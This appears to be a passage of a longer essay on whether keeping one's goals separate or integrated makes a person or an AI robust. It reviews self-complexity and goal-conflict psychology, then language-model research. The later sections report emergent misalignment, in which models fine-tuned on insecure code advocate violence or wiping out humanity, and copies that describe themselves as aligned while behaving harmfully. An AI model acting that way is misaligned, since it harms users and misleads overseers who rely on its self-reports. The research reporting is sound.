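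Loreth and Paffrath tested buffering more directly than most earlier researchers by randomly assigning people to think about themselves in a simpler or more complex way. But a few minutes of listing probably changes what people are thinking about more than how their self-image is organised. Even the "complex" groups had average H scores of about 0.6 to 0.7, whereas the least complex student in Linville's first experiment had scored 1.4, though the comparison is rough because the lists of traits differed. Loreth and Paffrath's groups also differed in how positively they rated the aspects they described. In their first experiment, people who described only their body size rated that aspect 2.6 out of 10 for positivity, while people in the other groups rated theirs about 7 on average.

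Loreth and Paffrath also describe a preregistered study by Banas and Smyth as support for buffering. In that study, people with a larger number of very positive self-aspects had higher well-being after allowing for stress. This shows that they were better off in general, but buffering would require their advantage to be greater under more stress.

### Keeping good and bad apart

People can also divide their self-image by separating the good from the bad. Stopa and colleagues describe a theory by the psychologist Carolin Showers, in which a person with a compartmentalised self-image sees mostly positive traits in some aspects of himself and mostly negative ones in others. He might think of himself as a loving son but a thoughtless friend. With an integrated self-image, he would think of himself as a loving but sometimes thoughtless son.

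Compartmentalising takes less mental effort, and people who do it feel better as long as the positive aspects matter more to them. They are at risk when stress brings a negative aspect to mind, because that aspect contains nothing good to offset the bad. In one study, students with compartmentalised self-images were more sensitive to rejection in the laboratory. Stopa and colleagues found more compartmentalisation in 26 people with high social anxiety than in 26 with little, although this comparison can't show which came first.

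This is evidence against one kind of separation. The doctor's letter about the clinic's funding couldn't correct a rumour she kept in another compartment, and a person's good opinion of himself as a son can't console him elsewhere if he thinks of it only at home.

Research on self-concept differentiation, or how differently people rate their own traits in different roles, seems to point the same way. Pilarska and Suchańska report that depression consistently tends to be higher, and self-esteem lower, in people who see themselves very differently from role to role. But they add that critics regard part of this link as a statistical artefact, because one common score reflects both how much people's ratings vary and how high they are on average.

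### Can aspects of self stand in for ends?

Some aspects involve ends. Someone who thinks of herself as a doctor and a daughter probably wants to treat patients and look after her parents. But the pile labelled "bad traits" in Linville's study isn't an end, and a person can have an end, such as seeing Venice, that hardly affects how she sees herself.

The links are an even worse match. If the doctor is patient and gentle both at the clinic and with her parents, the two aspects overlap, but she could lose one without losing the other. She may instead be brisk at work and playful at home, so that the aspects don't overlap. But if the clinic job is her only way of living near her parents, she would still lose both by losing the job. Linville recognised this difference and gave the example of a woman whose husband's admiration depends on her professional success. If her career fails, she may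 lose his admiration too, however she thinks about the two. Linville chose to study how people connect aspects in their minds, not how events connect them in the world.

The outcomes also differ, because self-complexity studies measure mood, self-esteem or illness rather than how many ends a person keeps. Someone who loses her job may feel dreadful for a month but keep every other end, or may stay calm and give up several. Low mood can make the remaining ends harder to pursue, so the findings are indirectly relevant to robustness.

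Some researchers have come closer to studying ends by asking people about the future. Koch and Shepperd describe work by Niedenthal and colleagues, who measured the complexity of the selves that people thought they might become. People with more complex future selves were less elated by good news about their future performance and somewhat less affected by bad news. The complexity of their present selves made no difference to either reaction. If this holds more widely, the variety of people's plans, rather than of their current roles, may protect them when their plans are threatened.

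Variety can make choosing harder. Halberstadt and colleagues had people think about their future selves in either three or seven categories. Those with seven found decisions about careers and hobbies harder and were less satisfied with the decisions they made. The doctor might have the same trouble if she judged each job by its effects on her work, her parents, her marriage and her friends.

### Conflict and help among goals

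Other psychologists have studied ends directly by asking people to list their "strivings", the things they typically try to do in everyday life. In two studies for *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), Emmons and King had 88 undergraduates list 15 strivings each, then rate how much the strivings conflicted with one another and how ambivalent they felt about each one. Students who reported more conflict and ambivalence tended to feel worse and to have more physical complaints.

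In a study the following year, Emmons and King measured how independent people's strivings were. Under Linville's hypothesis, people with more independent strivings should have steadier moods. Koch and Shepperd report that Emmons and King found the opposite, and that people with stronger mood swings also had less complex plans for achieving their strivings. This fits the idea that having several ways to reach each end, a form of alternative support, matters more than keeping ends apart. But Emmons and King measured everything at about the same time, and their own explanation was that people who react strongly seek out stimulation by leading complicated lives.

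Riediger and Freund (2008), in *Me against myself*, call the evidence that inner conflict harms well-being "overwhelming". Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, also think that conflict is bad for people, but they found weaker evidence of harm from conflict between goals than from ambivalence or from a gap between how people are and how they want to be. The two claims are compatible because Riediger and Freund's covers every kind of inner conflict. A 2017 meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal found that people with more conflict between their goals tended to report lower well-being and more distress.

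Distress may also cause conflict, or make people notice it more. When the doctor is exhausted, she may feel she has to choose between her work and her parents even in a week when she has time for both. The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* describes a survey of more than 200 young adults, in which people with more goal conflict had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But conflict didn't predict whether their symptoms would get worse over the next month.

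Fewer psychologists have looked at how goals help one another. In *Coherence and Congruence* (1995), Sheldon and Kasser asked people how far their strivings helped one another and their longer-term goals, and found that people with better-integrated strivings tended to have higher well-being. This is perhaps the most direct psychological support for integration, but like the research on conflict, it describes people whose goals are still in place. A striving that helps three others may make life go well until it fails, and the effect of losing it then depends on whether the other three have alternative support.

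The evidence on losing a goal is about how people recover. *Goal adjustment capacities and health* (2017), a meta-analysis, looked at people's ability to give up goals and take up new ones. People who take up new goals more readily had better psychological health (an effect of about 0.17) and slightly better physical health (0.07). In groups at risk of depression, they also had fewer depressive symptoms (0.21), while people who gave up goals more readily had very slightly more (0.04).

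These effects are small, but they suggest that letting go of a lost end doesn't help much unless something replaces it. They are compatible with both integration and separation. The man who sings, grows tomatoes and writes letters already has two other ends to turn to if the choir folds. The doctor has more to rebuild if the clinic closes, but her other ends are a better guide to what to look for next.

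## Evidence from language models: coherent preferences and spreading changes

Psychologists can't remove one of a person's ends to see which others go with it, but researchers can do something closer to that with language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it to answer like a helpful assistant. Researchers can ask it thousands of questions without earlier answers affecting later ones. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one behaviour, and check what else has changed. People disagree about whether models have ends, so "preferences" here means only patterns in a model's choices.

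### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They made each model choose between two descriptions at a time. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option. The 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so a program picked the most informative ones.

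They then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell-shaped normal curve. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and every variance is 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84 per cent of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should then choose the first over the third 98 per cent of the time. If it chose the third half the time, the utility function would fit badly.

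The fit was better in larger models, and circular preferences, like those of the doctor's colleague with three job offers, were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice between a pair were random.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models value means according to the ends they are likely to bring about. They wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome, for example, a 70 per cent chance compared with 20 per cent. The larger the model, the more closely its preferences between starting points matched the outcomes those points were likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it seems to have depended on what the models had learned about causes and effects.

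These results show that larger models choose more consistently among fixed descriptions. They are weaker evidence of integration, since preferences can be consistent without depending on one another.

### Preferences on a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a utility function's good fit to a model's choices shows even that the model's values are coherent. A model that prefers a mild recession to some other event should also prefer a milder recession to that event. Fitting a utility function to the original choices doesn't test whether it does.

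Ajayi and colleagues took descriptions from the same set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property. Each description and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder from worst to best. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, which left 100 of the 146 ladders. The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one.

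The average pass rate across 16 model set-ups was 59.5 per cent. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97 per cent of the time. So a model may choose the better version of an event over the worse one, the worse one over some other event, and that other event over the better version.

The test is strict, because one small fall anywhere in six steps is a failure. If falls were independent, an 8 per cent chance of one at each step would produce the average result. A model can also pass by choosing the same way at every step, which makes sense when the other statement is far better or worse than anything on the ladder. A high pass rate can therefore partly reflect easy comparisons. Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, which had also written the ladders, had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but the smallest share of cases with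 a statistically clear upward trend, 58 per cent.

Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to 80 per cent of the comparisons, based on the step number and the identity of the other statement, and used it to predict the language model's choices in the rest. Given one trial in which the language model had chosen the ladder's version and one in which it hadn't, the statistical model correctly identified which was which about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the step numbers were shuffled.

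A model's choices can be predictable without being strictly ordered. For GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training as an assistant, the step number helped to predict choices on 99 per cent of ladders, but the model's pass rate for strict ordering was only 10 per cent. A utility function could describe its general tendency well and still miss many reversals.

Many models can write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows how this changed the pass rate.

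| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of its family) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models more than size did, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best in its family, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. But this comparison covers only three models, and developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

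Pass rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 38 per cent for personal freedom and 68 per cent for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but the averages come from only three ladders for personal freedom and four for life and species.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a question fails differently from one whose answers are scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these failures by collecting at least 30 answers to most questions and splitting the error into two parts:

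error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It can rise while a model improves. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.03, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.05, but error-incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent.

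The models, all from 2025, answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed software. The longer they reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. This held even when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, so it is not only because harder questions take longer. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

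This need not conflict with the benefit of reasoning in the ladder tests, because allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of the models that Hägele and colleagues tested. Averaging several answers also reduced it. Error-incoherence was high when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question.

Random errors can make an agent fragile in a way that has little to do with links among its ends. Even if the agent has only one end, small errors can add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known right answers or simple objectives, so their study can't show how often models consistently pursue the wrong end. They expect systematic errors to matter more when developers reward the wrong thing during training.

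### Training on bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior "emergent misalignment".

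*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in the original study the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it.

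Other teams have found the same effect, but not in every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families it tested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently across repeated training runs. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples, most of which had matched sets of good ones. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase in the bad behaviour, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models after training on bad examples, and were near zero after training on good ones. The highest-scoring model had also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

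A single rate can hide differences in what has changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Two fine-tuned models with the same overall rate on the original eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one of these behaviours.

### Integrated values or a shared feature?

Perhaps the model had something like a system of values, in which writing safe code, telling the truth and not harming people depended on one another. Damage to one would then damage the others. Or perhaps many behaviours relied on the same internal feature, which the training strengthened. They would then change together because of a common cause, as the doctor's reasons for staying in the village would change together if the factory closed.

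Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for shared features. They used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into millions of features, then looked for those that became more active after training on bad code or bad advice. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", is usually active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text. Fine-tuning that rewards bad code then strengthens a malicious character, because this makes bad code more likely, and the character's other habits come with it.

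Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also seem to share some of the components that produce misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each copy's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how far each head pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for every copy. Restoring the original output of a copy's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical copy, from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial copy and from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports copy. Restoring randomly chosen heads had much less effect. The exact percentages are uncertain because the final test used only nine prompts.

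But one feature can't explain everything. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions further from the training examples drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that internal activity before the narrow training could predict alignment scores after it.

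Li and colleagues also tried to remove the misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Suppressing the internal direction linked to misalignment in that model reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but suppressing the direction they had found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. Models trained on similar kinds of advice may therefore share a feature that a model trained on code lacks.

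Two further results are evidence against the idea that the broad misalignment and the bad coding depend on each other. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training. By the last copy before broad misalignment became detectable, models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice. This removed nearly all the broad misalignment, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code.

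### When behaviour and self-description disagree

If a model had one integrated set of values, we might expect its descriptions of itself to change with its behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that, across 15 models, the harmfulness of a model's stated intentions had a correlation of 0.90 with the harmfulness of its behaviour.

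*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports more mixed results from six copies of one model. The researchers asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet all six behaved harmfully. When the researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each question, the copy trained on bad legal advice was harmful 92 per cent of the time.

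Behaviour changed a great deal in those three copies, but self-description changed much less. This resembles fragmentation, but it gives no protection. Anyone who relied on the model's description of itself would miss the problem.

### How easily models recover

The damage in emergent misalignment spreads widely, but a little training can repair it. Wang and colleagues brought their misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Most of the good behaviour returned without anyone retraining each part of it, which is robustness through repair.

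*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) suggests caution about such recoveries. Rao and colleagues trained a smaller model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model recovered within 40 examples of good advice and then seemed to resist the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice worked again, so the apparent repair had depended partly on answer length, a superficial feature of the examples.

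### Changing one fact

Changing one fact in a model should also change its answers about related facts. If someone edits a model so that it names a different woman as a person's mother, its answers about that person's grandparents should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested about 5,000 edits and found that the leading methods often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. At least in those models, the links among facts seemed to depend more on computation during answering than on how each fact was stored. How widely a change spreads is therefore a poor measure of how well a system is integrated, since bad code had effects that nobody intended and these edits often lacked effects that logic required.

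### If models have no ends

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on deception, flattery and emergent misalignment often overinterprets models' behaviour, because its concepts are vague and its experiments seldom establish causes. If models have no ends, none of these experiments shows an end failing. The experiments still show that many outputs can change together because they depend on shared mechanisms, which is a reason to look for common causes in people too, as in Mill's crisis.

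If models do have ends, researchers would still need to test which of their preferences depend on others. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. But the retraining altered many preferences at once. A better test would remove a single preference and then ask the model about the means to it. Suppose a model preferred the clinic job for the doctor because it would let her both treat patients and live near her parents. If researchers trained away the preference for her living near her parents, the clinic should lose that advantage over the hospital, but the preference for her treating patients should not change. If both preferences weakened, researchers would also have to check whether they shared some feature before concluding that one end had supported the other.
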